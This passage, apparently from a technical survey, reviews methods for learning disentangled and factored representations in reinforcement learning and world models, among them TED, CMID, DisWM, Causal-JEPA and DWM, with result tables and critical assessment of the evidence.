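The second latent does the same thing in the first two rows, so the first latent's term would have to be higher for 0 → 1 than for 0 → −1. The last two rows require the opposite. No classifier of this form can meet both requirements, so the encoder can reduce the loss by separating colour from position.

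The formula comes from a 2017 method by Hyvärinen and Morioka for recovering independent factors from time series. Their guarantee that the method recovers these factors doesn't apply to TED, because an agent's behaviour changes as it learns and its actions make factors depend on each other.

### New colours and new levels

Dunion and colleagues added TED to three existing algorithms. RAD trains agents on randomly cropped images, SVEA trains them on both original and altered images, and PPO is a standard method for learning policies. The simulated tasks for RAD and SVEA included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, walking, and reaching with a robot arm. These agents trained with colours from a small range around the originals, then switched to an equally large set of new colours. The PPO agents trained on 100 levels of each of two video games, CoinRun and Jumper,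 then switched to 100 new levels.

TED improved generalisation in every task, but sometimes only after further training. In many of the colour tests, the agent did well immediately. In others, including the cart and pole with RAD, its score fell and then recovered as training continued in the new colours. In the games, the main benefit was faster recovery, although TED also improved zero-shot performance in Jumper. Some of the agents without TED never recovered.

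Dunion and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the policy still put some weight on the colour latents. The red-only policy in the first section had the same problem, and separating colour from position does not solve it.

The other baselines included CURL, which trains an encoder to match two altered versions of the same image, and DrQ, which averages its value estimates over several altered versions. To measure disentanglement, the team held one factor fixed while the others varied, and tested whether a linear classifier could name the fixed factor from the changes in the latents. These are the scores before the colours changed:

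| Method | Cart, RAD tests | Finger, RAD tests | Arm, RAD tests | Cart, SVEA tests | Walker, SVEA tests | Arm, SVEA tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With TED | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| RAD or SVEA alone | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| CURL | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DrQ | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

TED always raised the disentanglement score of the algorithm it was added to. But CURL scored higher than TED on the finger task and on the cart task with SVEA, yet TED still recovered faster. Either the score leaves out something important or disentanglement is not the main reason for the recovery.

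The algorithms received the same altered images with and without TED, so data augmentation alone can't explain the difference TED made. A general benefit from having an auxiliary task is harder to rule out. When the team replaced TED's classifier with a linear one on the cart task, the agent generalised better than with RAD alone but worse than with full TED. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on TED's classifier. The rest may not come from disentanglement either, because a linear classifier is also worse at checking whether two values match. A classifier that could both match values and combine latents would have been a better comparison.

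*Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Haket, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, reports mixed results for TED and for an extension that gives each latent its own small neural network. When colours changed during an episode, both learned tasks that RAD could not. On the finger task, the extension consistently generalised well to new colours, but TED's score dropped sharply when the colours changed gradually during an episode. Neither generalised well to new colours on the cart task. In CoinRun, plain PPO learned fastest and its score dropped little on new levels, while TED did worse. Plain PPO also did best in a car-racing game with changing friction.

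Haket tried to match the original algorithms and settings but got different results, though Haket's CoinRun levels were easy and Dunion's were hard. Haket also judged the disentanglement score unreliable because it depends heavily on the number of factors and the diversity of the samples.

### Green cars and aggressive drivers

TED assumes that the factors are independent, but they often aren't. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving agent trained where aggressive drivers often have green cars. The agent may encode aggression and car colour together, and could then misjudge a calm driver in a green car.

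The experiments used a similar correlation. Each task had two versions of the body the agent controls, such as a cart with a long pole (A) and a wider cart with a short pole (B), and each version needed a different policy. In training, A was blue in 95% of its episodes and green in the rest, while B was green in 95% and blue in the rest.

Identifying the body takes one bit of information, and its colour supplies 0.71 bits of that. If one latent represents the body and another the colour, the two therefore share 0.71 bits. A method that forces latents to be independent would penalise this representation, even though it is correct.

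A worse code would avoid the penalty by using one latent for colour and another for whether the body has its usual colour. These latents are independent because 95% of bodies have their usual colour, whether they are blue or green. But neither latent identifies the body on its own. A policy could do well in 95% of episodes by acting on colour alone, and would then fail if the colours were swapped.

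### Independence given the past

The team's method, CMID, asks for something weaker. Once we know a latent's previous value and the agent's last action, the other latents should tell us nothing more about its current value. CMID therefore tries to minimise the conditional mutual information

*I*(*z*ⁿₜ ; *z*⁻ⁿₜ | *z*ⁿₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

for each latent *n*, where *z*⁻ⁿ means all the other latents and *a* is the action. It does this by adversarial training:

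1. For each observation in a batch, CMID finds the five others with the most similar previous value of latent *n* and previous action.
2. It makes a shuffled code by keeping latent *n* and taking the other latents from one of those neighbours.
3. A network called a discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones.
4. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

When the code correctly uses separate latents for body and colour, the neighbours of an observation of body A also show body A, so about 95% of them are blue. Shuffling colours among these neighbours leaves the mixture of body-colour pairs unchanged, so the discriminator cannot tell the shuffled codes from the originals. Without the conditioning, the shuffle would also draw colours from observations of body B. Green would then appear with body A about half of the time, and the discriminator could easily identify the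 shuffled codes.

Conditioning on the action alone would not work, because it can make unrelated factors informative about each other. Suppose an agent pushes hard only if the pole is long or has fallen. If we know that it pushed hard and that the pole is short, we can infer that the pole has fallen. In theory, CMID should condition on the latent's whole history and all previous actions, but the team found that using two or three past steps instead of one slowed learning.

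Some bad codes still satisfy the condition. The code for colour and "usual colour" is one example, because both latents stay constant within an episode, so each one's previous value determines its current value. CMID does penalise a code that mixes the body with something that moves, such as the angle of the pole. For factors that never change within an episode, finding the right code also depends on the reward or the network's own biases.

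### Swapping the colours

The team added CMID to SVEA, then swapped the correlation so that A was usually green and B usually blue. These are the average zero-shot scores, out of a maximum of 1,000:

| Method | Cart | Walker | Finger | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 746 | 794 | 940 | 826 |
| SVEA with TED | 577 | 543 | 755 | 624 |
| SVEA | 233 | 461 | 634 | 686 |
| CURL | 262 | 286 | 386 | 306 |
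| DrQ | 201 | 417 | 843 | 532 |

In a second test, each body was equally likely to be either colour, and CMID again had the highest score in every task. Across the eight comparisons, its score was on average 77% higher than SVEA's, with gains from 20% to 220%. TED did better than SVEA in three of the four tasks in the table, so assuming independence did not always hurt performance.

Unlike some of the results for TED, these scores did not depend on further training. But all four combinations of body and colour had occurred in training, with each rare one making up 2.5% of episodes, so the test changed only how often each combination occurred. CMID also improved performance before the swap, partly because SVEA without CMID had learned the rare combinations badly. Some of CMID's lead therefore reflects better learning of the original task. In a separate test on the cart task with 216 other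 colours, CMID averaged 692 and SVEA 220.

The best evidence that the conditioning matters is that a version without it, which minimised ordinary mutual information, did worse on the cart task both in training and after the swap. This version was also an auxiliary task, so having one doesn't by itself explain CMID's results. The evidence that CMID disentangled the factors is weaker. Images show which pixels affect each latent, and some latents responded mainly to the length of the pole. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by the same researchers, says that the field still has no measure of disentanglement for correlated factors. CMID increased running time by 67%.

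### Replacing unfamiliar values

Batra and Sukhatme question whether success after data augmentation shows that an agent can handle new conditions. Some methods randomly recolour images during training and are then tested on randomly recoloured scenes, so the training data may already cover the test conditions. Their method, ALDA, uses no augmentation. It learns a disentangled code alongside the policy and replaces each latent's value with the nearest value in a list learned for that latent.

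This could help the red-only policy. In the axis-aligned code from the first section, a blue shape on the right is (1, 1). If the colour latent has only been 0, ALDA would change the code to (0, 1), and the policy would treat the shape as a red one in the same place. In the rotated code, the same shape is (0, 1.4), but the second latent for red shapes ranges only from 0 to 0.7. Replacing 1.4 with 0.7 would make the shape appear halfway between left and right. ALDA therefore needs latents that separate the factors.

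Batra and Sukhatme report zero-shot generalisation to extreme colours, shaking cameras and background videos. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports similar success on simulated and real robots for disentangled codes with this kind of memory, also without augmentation. Both results come from combining disentanglement with memory, so they don't show how much disentanglement would achieve by itself.

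### Factors as things an agent can control

Another approach is to define factors by what the agent can do. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, look for aspects of the world that some policy can change while leaving the others mostly alone. The agent learns the code and these policies together, using a reward called selectivity:

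selectivity = E[ log( *A*(*h*′, *h*, *φ*) / average of *A*(*h*′, *h*, *φ*′) ) ]

*h* and *h*′ are the codes before and after the agent acts, *φ* is the factor it tried to change, and *A* measures how well the change in the code matches a factor. The average is over all the factors *φ*′ the agent could have chosen. With four factors, selectivity is log 4 if the change matches only the intended one, and log 1, which is zero, if it matches all four equally well.

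In a small maze, the agent learned perpendicular directions for its horizontal and vertical position without any reward from the game. In another test with two movable digits, each of the four coordinates had at least one latent that varied almost linearly with it. But training was unstable, and the method often found only some of the possible factors.

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, compare the effects of each action with what happens if the agent does nothing. Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light, either of which may occasionally change by itself. For an action *a* and the option of doing nothing, *a*₀, their method learns the ratio

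log [ *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*) / *T*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*₀) ]

where *T* is the probability of the next observation *x*′ given the current one *x*. Pressing the power switch doesn't affect how the light's colour changes, so the colour's probabilities cancel and the ratio depends only on the power.

They prove that this identifies the controllable factors if, among other conditions, every factor responds to some action and each action affects at most one latent. The method recovered these factors from images of three grid-based games better than the other methods they tested. It isn't designed to separate factors that the agent can't control, such as the background colours in the TED experiments.

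*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces T2RD, which uses dynamics to identify what a policy should ignore. T2RD first separates content from visual style by comparing original and altered images. Content can still include irrelevant things, such as the agent's shadow, so T2RD also trains the content code to predict its own next value from the agent's action. It had the best results on two sets of control tasks, but part of the improvement came from combining two kinds of augmentation. T2RD separates relevant from irrelevant information, and need not give each relevant factor its own latent.

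*Learning Disentangled Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Self-Supervised Learning* (Raman, 2025) proposes a stricter definition based on dynamics. A representation is factored if each factor's next value depends only on the action and a few current factors, and disentangled if that value depends only on the action and the factor's own current value. Many ordinary tasks can't meet the stricter condition. For example, whether a locked door opens depends on whether the agent has the key, however cleanly the representation separates the two.

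## DisWM and world models with a state divided into factors

Most of the agents described so far choose actions directly from a representation of the current state. An agent whose world model also predicts the effects of its actions can practise or plan inside the model. Dividing the model's state into factors might make these predictions easier to learn, or let an agent reuse part of the model in a new task.

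### Dreamer and joint-embedding models

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn their policies from imagined experience. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the first version handled only continuous control, such as moving joints. The second surpassed human performance on Atari games, and the third learns many kinds of task with the same settings. Its state has two parts, a memory *h* and a list of latents *z*. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *DiffDreamer* (2026) both describe how the third version works:

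1. A recurrent network updates the memory *h* from the previous state and the last action.
2. An encoder turns the current image into the latents *z*.
3. A predictor guesses *z* from *h*, without the image, and learns to match the encoder.
4. From *h* and *z*, the model predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and a decoder redraws the image.
5. To train the policy, the model runs forward from a real state without any new images. The policy chooses each action, step 3 supplies the latents, and the model predicts the rewards. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the total future reward from each imagined state, and the policy learns to increase it.

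The newest version, Dreamer 4, predicts events in Minecraft much more accurately than earlier world models, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). In principle, such models can also learn from a fixed dataset, so an agent can train entirely in imagination.

The decoder in step 4 gives the state a reason to include whatever affects many pixels, even if the task doesn't depend on it. JEPAs, the joint-embedding models mentioned earlier, have no such decoder, because they predict codes instead of images. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train one on recorded images and actions, without rewards. Its loss is

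‖pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + *λ* · SIGReg(*Z*)

The first term is the error in predicting the next code from the current code and action. On its own, this term would let the encoder give every image the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but carry no information about the image. The second term prevents this collapse by projecting the codes onto 1,024 random directions and penalising departures from a bell curve along each one.

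To act, LeWorldModel encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It samples sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and repeatedly refines the ones that end closest to the encoded goal. This planner uses the world model every time it acts, whereas a Dreamer agent no longer needs its world model once it has learned a policy. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained image encoders.

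Nothing in this loss favours one latent per factor. If we rotated all the codes by 45 degrees and adjusted the predictor to match, the prediction errors, the round distribution of codes and the distances to the goal would all stay the same, so the planner would choose the same actions. A factored state can help a planner like this only by making the predictions more accurate or reducing the computation they need.

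### Learning factors from videos of another task

DARLA learned its factors before the task, and TED learned them during it. *Disentangled World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DisWM, which learns them both before and during the task. DisWM is built on the second version of Dreamer. It learns factors from videos of one task and uses them to speed up learning in another.

The team made the videos by training a DreamerV2 agent on the source task in scenes with varying colours. They kept a million frames but discarded the actions and rewards. The pretraining loss has three parts:

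reconstruction error + β₁ KL(*q*(*z*ₜ|*z*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) ‖ *p*(*ẑ*ₜ|*z*ₜ₋₁)) + β₂ KL(*q*(*z*ₜ|*o*ₜ) ‖ *N*(0, *I*))

Here *o*ₜ is the image at time *t*. The middle term trains the model to predict the next latents from the previous ones. The last term is the β-VAE penalty on each image's 20 latents, with the usual prior, *N*(0, *I*). The team set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0.015.

The obvious way to reuse this model would be to copy its weights into the new agent and continue training. Wang and colleagues argue that this tends to overwrite the disentangled features when the two tasks are very different. They keep the pretrained model instead and add a penalty to the new model's loss:

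η KL(*z*_pretrained ‖ *z*_new)

This is called latent distillation. If one of the pretrained latents represents background colour, the penalty can push the matching latent in the new model to represent it too. The penalty's weight η falls from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, so it constrains the new model less as the model adapts to its own task.

The new model also learns from actions and rewards, as in Dreamer. Its loss keeps the β-VAE penalty at the same weight of 0.015, which still encourages disentanglement while the agent gathers new data. The policy trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps, and this part of training doesn't update the world model. Reward can still affect the code, though, because the world model learns to predict it.

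Wang and colleagues suggest that actions and rewards also improve disentanglement by making the data more diverse. Their evidence is a plot in which codes from the new task are more spread out than codes from the videos. But the videos showed a running cheetah and the new task used a walking robot, so the change of body may explain the difference.

### What DisWM gained

The main experiments used six pairs of tasks:

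| Source of videos | New task |
|---|---|
| Running cheetah | Walking robot |
| Two-link reaching arm | Running cheetah |
| Running cheetah | Standing hopper |
| Finger spinning an object | Two-link reaching arm |
| Finger spinning an object | Swinging up a pole on a cart |
| Two-link reaching arm | Arm pushing a cylinder |

In the last pair, the body, actions and reward all change. The reaching arm moves in a plane and has two action values, each between −1 and 1, while the pushing arm has more joints and seven action values, each between −2 and 2. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 for reaching and from −4.49 to 0 for pushing.

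The baselines were TED, CURL, APV (which also pretrains on videos without actions), and DreamerV2 with and without pretraining on the source task. Wang and colleagues report that DisWM performed best overall, followed by the pretrained DreamerV2. The pretrained DreamerV2 learned much less efficiently when the tasks were very different, as with the pushing arm.

These results are learning curves over a million steps, and the colours changed halfway through. The agents continued training after the change, so the curves mainly show sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs to reach a given score. The supplement to *Disentangled World Models* (2025) gives some final scores against newer baselines:

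| Videos | New task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | ContextWM | DisWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Running cheetah | 662 ± 9 | 510 ± 15 | 661 ± 49 | 817 ± 59 |
| Walking robot | Walking humanoid | 12 ± 17 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 | 147 ± 85 |
| Spinning finger | Closing a drawer | not tested | 3% | 37% | 77% |
| Spinning finger | Opening a drawer | not tested | 43% | 23% | 70% |

The first two rows are scores out of 1,000, and the other two are success rates. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned world model, and ContextWM pretrains on varied real-world videos. DisWM scored 23% more than DreamerV3 on the cheetah task. It also scored highest on the humanoid task, though its score of 147 was still poor.

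The drawer tasks come closest to testing zero-shot transfer. The agents trained with a grid texture and then a wood texture, and encountered a metal texture only in testing. DisWM's lead is large, but the comparison includes only two other agents and doesn't isolate the effect of disentangling.

DisWM had 5.8 million parameters, compared with 12.1 million for DreamerV2, so a larger network does not explain its results. However, it learned from a million extra frames that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 did not have.

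The team ran ablations on the cheetah and the walking robot, removing one component at a time. Without distillation, the agent did worse, especially early in training. Removing the disentangling penalty from either stage slowed learning. That slowdown is the best evidence that the penalty helped, but as with DARLA, changing the penalty's weight also changes how much information the latents carry. The team found that a low weight left the latents entangled and a high one harmed reconstruction. They show images in which changing one latent changes only one attribute, such as the colour of the arm, but they don't report a disentanglement score.

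It is also unclear what DisWM transfers between such different bodies. On the cart and pole task, pretraining on videos of a finger, a reaching arm, a walking robot or a hopper was better in each case than no pretraining. The shared knowledge may be about colours and backgrounds, or distillation may steady the early stages of training. Distilling from an equally informative but entangled model would help to distinguish between these explanations. Wang and colleagues say that disentangling remains difficult in complex environments and that they have not yet explored backgrounds that change over time.

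### Splitting the predicted state into perpendicular parts

Cui, Heng and Ouyang (2026), in *Orthogonal JEPA*, divide the state that a JEPA predicts. They worry that an undivided state lets a few dominant signals take up most of the model's capacity. Their method learns *K* sets of directions, *B*₁ to *B*_K, and uses each set to extract one part of the target code:

*z*⁽ᵏ⁾ = *B*ₖᵀ*z*

Each part has its own predictor, and the model combines the predicted parts into a complete state for a planner or decoder to use. A penalty keeps the directions perpendicular:

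Σₖ ‖*B*ₖᵀ*B*ₖ − *I*‖² + Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖*B*ᵢᵀ*B*ⱼ‖²

The first sum gives the directions within each part unit length and makes them perpendicular to one another. The second makes different parts perpendicular. Two more penalties keep the parts and the encoder's outputs varying across examples, since a part that never changed would be easy to predict.

For example, the code (3, 1) has parts 2.6 and −1.8 along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying each direction by its part and adding the results gives (3, 1) again. The squares of the parts also add up to the squared length of the code, since 2.6² + 1.8² = 3² + 1² = 10.

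When the directions are exactly perpendicular, the total squared prediction error is the same whether we measure it on the whole code or add it up over the parts. Any set of perpendicular directions satisfies the perpendicularity penalty equally well, including directions that mix colour with position, so any preference for meaningful directions has to come from elsewhere, such as the separate predictors. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that perpendicular parts need not be independent or disentangled.

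They compared the method with standard JEPAs in five areas. These are some of the results:

| Test | Measure | Standard JEPA | Orthogonal JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image changes, DINOv3 encoder | Accuracy on withheld combinations | 57.2% | 58.1% |
| Image changes, SigLIP2 encoder | Accuracy on withheld combinations | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Future health events | Average precision–recall area | 0.711 | 0.718 |
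| Water molecules after 100 steps | Position error (lower is better) | 2.536 Å | 2.459 Å |
| Planning, inverted pendulum | Return | 18.1 ± 2.3 | 30.6 ± 3.8 |
| Planning, cheetah | Return | −11.2 ± 0.8 | −8.5 ± 0.6 |
| Planning, two-legged walker | Return | 4.9 ± 12.6 | 45.1 ± 11.2 |

The image test is the most relevant to unseen combinations. A readout had to identify where an image had changed and what kind of change it was, including combinations of location and type of change that were left out of its training. Splitting the state improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

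The planning gains are larger in relative terms. Both models trained on the same 500 recordings of random actions, so the gain is a higher final score from the same data. But each model had only three training runs, and the cheetah's return stayed negative. The models received the simulator's state variables instead of images, so these tests don't show whether the method can find factors in pixels. The comparison changes the separate predictors and the perpendicularity penalty together, so either could be responsible for the gains. None of the planning tests measured transfer to a new task.

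### Why interchangeable objects don't fit a fixed list

All the codes so far have a fixed number of latents, each with a fixed role. This suits a scene with one cube. But Dittadi points out that with a second cube, the code must either gain new factors or stop being disentangled.

Identical objects cause a deeper problem. Suppose an image shows two identical blue balls, one on the left at position 0 and one on the right at position 1. If the first latent is "position of ball 1" and the second is "position of ball 2", both (0, 1) and (1, 0) describe the image correctly, because nothing in it determines which ball is ball 1. The usual identifiability theorems, including the one for pairs of images described earlier, assume that different factor values always produce different images. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) note in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation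 learning* that identical objects violate this assumption.

An encoder can't avoid the problem by always listing the balls in some order. If the two balls slowly circle their midpoint, after half a turn they have swapped places and the image is the same as at the start, so the encoder must output the same code. But if the first latents had followed one ball smoothly, they would now give the other ball's starting position. The code must therefore jump at some point during the turn, even though the image changes smoothly. Neural networks have difficulty learning such jumps, and a method that compares images before and after a small change can lose track of which object moved.

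Mansouri and colleagues tested an existing disentangling method on images of *k* balls. The latents correlated almost perfectly with the true factors when colour identified each ball, but the average correlation was at most 1/*k*, or 0.25 for four balls, when the colours were random.

Their solution builds on Slot Attention and represents the scene as an unordered set of slots, one for each object. The same encoder produces every slot, so from an example of one ball moving, it also learns how to represent the positions of the others. They prove that learning the properties of *k* objects this way requires *k* times fewer kinds of change than learning them with one long list. Dittadi adds that a shared format should let a later network apply what it has learned about one object to another.

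### Causal-JEPA and hidden objects

Separating objects does not ensure that a predictor learns how they interact. It can often predict a rolling ball well by continuing the ball's own motion, and will then be wrong when another ball hits it. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, try to prevent this by hiding whole objects during training:

1. A frozen encoder turns each video frame into a fixed number of slots, each a vector of 128 numbers.
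2. The method chooses some objects at random and hides their slots in every past frame except the first, which identifies the object.
3. The predictor fills in the missing slots and predicts the future slots of all the objects. Its loss is the squared distance from the true slots.

If a visible ball suddenly changes direction, for example, the predictor may have to infer that the hidden ball hit it. After training, the predictor receives every object's full history.

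Nam and colleagues prove that a predictor can't reach the lowest possible error on hidden objects if it ignores information that the other objects provide. The result concerns prediction and doesn't show that the predictor finds causes. In the example, the visible ball's change of direction is an effect of the collision, but it still helps to locate the hidden ball.

Causal-JEPA was tested on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a particular object. A separate network answered the questions using slots, including Causal-JEPA's predictions of what came next. Hiding up to four of the seven slots during training raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%, and overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. The version trained without hidden slots used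 the same slots, so the improvement came from the training task.

The best number of objects to hide depended on the encoder. With an older encoder called SAVi, hiding up to two objects raised counterfactual accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding up to four reduced it to 34.1%.

The control test was Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner works like LeWorldModel's, except that it first matches each predicted slot to the most similar slot in the goal, because the slots may come in a different order. The main comparison was with DINO-WM, which represents an image as 196 patches:

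| Model | Numbers per time step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, with image patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| Object slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 768 | 60.7% |
| Object slots with a JEPA-style predictor | 768 | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Switching from patches to objects made planning much less successful at first. The new predictor and the hidden objects recovered most of the loss. The remaining advantage was faster planning, which took 673 seconds for 50 test runs instead of 5,763.

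It is less clear that hiding whole objects is essential. Nam and colleagues also tried hiding individual slots at random moments, and hiding "tubes", which are continuous blocks of slots over time:

| What the training hides | CLEVRER counterfactuals, 4/7 hidden | Push-T, 1/4 hidden | Push-T, 1/2 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objects | 68.8% | 88.7% | 82.7% |
| Random slots | 68.9% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
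| Tubes | 69.8% | 55.3% | 5.3% |

On CLEVRER, all three did about equally well at this level. On Push-T, hiding tubes worked very badly, but hiding random slots scored only four points lower than hiding whole objects at the lower level and slightly higher at the higher one.

Causal-JEPA improved final accuracy on CLEVRER and planning speed on Push-T. Neither test measured transfer to a new task or to unseen combinations. The slots separate objects from one another, but a single slot may still mix an object's colour with its position.

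*Do-JEPA* (2026) changes the events the model learns from, rather than only hiding objects from the predictor. It runs a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the agent's action and once with a reference action, and trains the model to predict the difference between the two outcomes. Adding this training to LeWorldModel reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a control trained on the same data. In three other tests, it reduced the error under changed physics by about 20%, which is some evidence of transfer. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model avoided the problem. The method also requires returning to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a robot in the real world.

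## DWM and the separation of an agent's actions from other causes

A world model can predict a familiar scene well without learning which part of a change the agent's action caused. Suppose gravity always pulls a ball down during training while an agent pushes it sideways. The model can learn one rule that covers both causes, and that rule will be wrong if gravity later pulls in another direction. Do-JEPA needs a simulator to isolate the effect of an action, but *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two causes using ordinary recordings.

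They call the part of a change that would have happened anyway the world effect, and the rest the action effect:

world effect = E[*z*ₜ₊₁ | history, *a*ₜ = 0] − *z*ₜ

action effect = (*z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ) − world effect

Here *z* is the model's code for the scene, and an action of 0 means the agent does nothing. If the ball would have fallen 2 units by itself but instead moves 2 units down and 3 to the right, the action effect is 3 units to the right. The two effects always add up to the total change because the second is defined as the remainder.

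The remainder therefore includes any interaction between the two causes, and interactions are common. According to *AnyGoal* (2026), a sum of the form *f*(*z*) + *g*(*a*) may describe an agent moving through empty space, but contact, grasping and collisions make the effect of an action depend on the state. For example, a push that misses a block doesn't move it.

To show the problem, the DWM team modified Push-T, a block-pushing task, so that the block slides under gravity even when the agent does nothing. LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns to predict the next code as a whole, succeeded in 94% of attempts at the original task but only 32% at the modified one, PushT-W. When the team mixed in 30% of frames in which the agent did nothing, success was still only 30%. But PushT-W is probably harder for any planner, because the block keeps sliding and must be in the right place at the end. The drop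 therefore doesn't measure how much harm comes from mixing the effects of the agent's actions with those of gravity.

### A second prediction head

LeWM's predictor combines recent codes and actions into an intermediate state *r*. A small network called a head then turns *r* into the predicted next code, *ẑ*. DWM adds a second head, the world head, which takes the same *r* and outputs *ẑ*ʷ. The action part is the difference, *ẑ*ᵃ = *ẑ* − *ẑ*ʷ.

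The world head's input already contains information about the action, so the head has to learn to ignore it. Training works as follows:

1. The model processes each example twice with the same history, once with the real current action and once with an action borrowed from another example.
2. A contrastive loss pushes the world head to give both versions similar outputs, and to give different examples different outputs.
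3. A second loss, |cos(*ẑ*ʷ, *ẑ*ᵃ)|, pushes the two parts to be perpendicular.
4. The original loss still trains *ẑ* to match the true next code.

If the world head absorbed the effect of the push, its output would change with the borrowed action and the contrastive loss would rise. A constant output wouldn't keep the loss low either, because the outputs for different examples must be distinguishable. The perpendicularity loss penalises overlap between the action part and the world head's output. For example, if *ẑ* is (3, 4) and the world head outputs (2, 0), the action part is (1, 4), and the cosine between the output and the action part is 0.24. If the head outputs (3, 0), the action part is (0, 4) and the cosine is 0.

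None of these losses compares the world head's output with what happens when the agent does nothing. Other descriptions of the situation that ignore the action, such as one based on the block's starting position, could also satisfy the contrastive loss. When the team substituted random actions, the variance of the world head's output was only 0.2% to 1.1% of the main head's. This shows that the world head had learned to ignore the action, but not that it had learned gravity.

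The separation also depends on the data. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* measures how much the action still varies once the state is known:

*ρ* = *λ*ₘᵢₙ(E[Cov(*a* | *z*)])

where *λ*ₘᵢₙ picks out the direction in which the action varies least. The data can't separate the two effects if *ρ* is 0, as with the earlier agent that always pushed blue shapes left and red shapes right. The PushT-W recordings came from an agent acting at random, which avoids this problem. Recordings of a skilled agent might not.

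### Tests with gravity and drift

The team discards the world head after training and plans with the original one. Any benefit must therefore come from how the extra losses changed the rest of the model. These are the results of adding DWM to LeWM:

| Task | What happens without the agent | Success, LeWM | Success, DWM | Prediction error, LeWM | Prediction error, DWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT-W | Block slides under gravity | 32.0% | 44.0% | 1.034 | 0.344 |
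| Reacher-W | Arm swings under gravity | 60.0% | 70.7% | 0.299 rad | 0.221 rad |
| TwoRoom-W | Agent drifts steadily | 60.0% | 76.7% | 0.382 | 0.261 |
| Ball-in-Cup | Ball moves under gravity and the pull of a string | 36.8% | 42.8% | 0.671 | 0.089 |

The errors on the first three tasks are for predictions 20 steps ahead. On those tasks, DWM also raised the success rate of DINO-WM, which plans with features from a frozen image encoder, by 10.2 percentage points on average. DWM made no clear difference to LeWM on the original versions of the tasks, which have little or no world effect.

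The prediction errors improved much more than the planning did. On PushT-W, the error one step ahead fell by 90%, but more than half of the attempts still failed. Except on Reacher-W, the errors are distances within each model's own representation. LeWM's encoder learns together with its predictor, so it can reduce this error by leaving out details that are hard to predict. The Reacher-W error is measured in joint angles, which makes the comparison fairer, and it fell by 26%.

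The most direct test of transfer changed the gravity. The models trained with a gravity vector of (45, 25) and then planned under (90, 0) and (0, 45), which differ from it in both direction and strength. DWM succeeded in 44% of attempts and LeWM in 30%, compared with 44% and 32% under the original gravity. DWM kept its advantage, but LeWM's success rate barely fell, so the test can't show that separating the causes protects a model from such a change. The new gravity may have had little effect because recent images show both planners how the block is moving.

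The evidence for the perpendicularity loss is also weak. Without it, success on PushT-W was 40% instead of 44%, a difference of two attempts out of 50. Reducing the contrastive loss to a third of its usual strength lowered success to 36%.

### Splitting a scene by control and reward

An older approach gives each cause its own part of the state. *Iso-Dream* (2022) extends Dreamer with separate branches for changes that the agent controls and changes that it doesn't. To encourage the split, it trains the model to infer the agent's actions from the changes they produce. The agent can then predict the uncontrollable branch further ahead and take those predictions into account. For a self-driving car, that branch might contain the other vehicles. Zhang, Du and colleagues argue that this division works less well when both causes act on the same object, as they do on the sliding block.

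Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, also ask whether each piece of information affects the reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of a reinforcement-learning task.) One of their examples is an agent that has to let as much sunlight as possible into a room. The two questions give four categories, which might contain the following:

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
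|---|---|---|
| **The agent controls it** | How far the curtains are open | The volume of the radio |
| **The agent doesn't control it** | Clouds | Cars passing outside |

Denoised MDPs keep only the information in the top-left cell. Ignoring the clouds is harmless if they add or subtract the same reward whatever the agent does. For example, if opening the curtains is worth 3 points and a clear sky is worth 2, the agent should open the curtains in any weather. But if opening the curtains gains 3 points in sunshine and loses 1 under cloud because the room gets cold, the agent needs to know whether it is cloudy.

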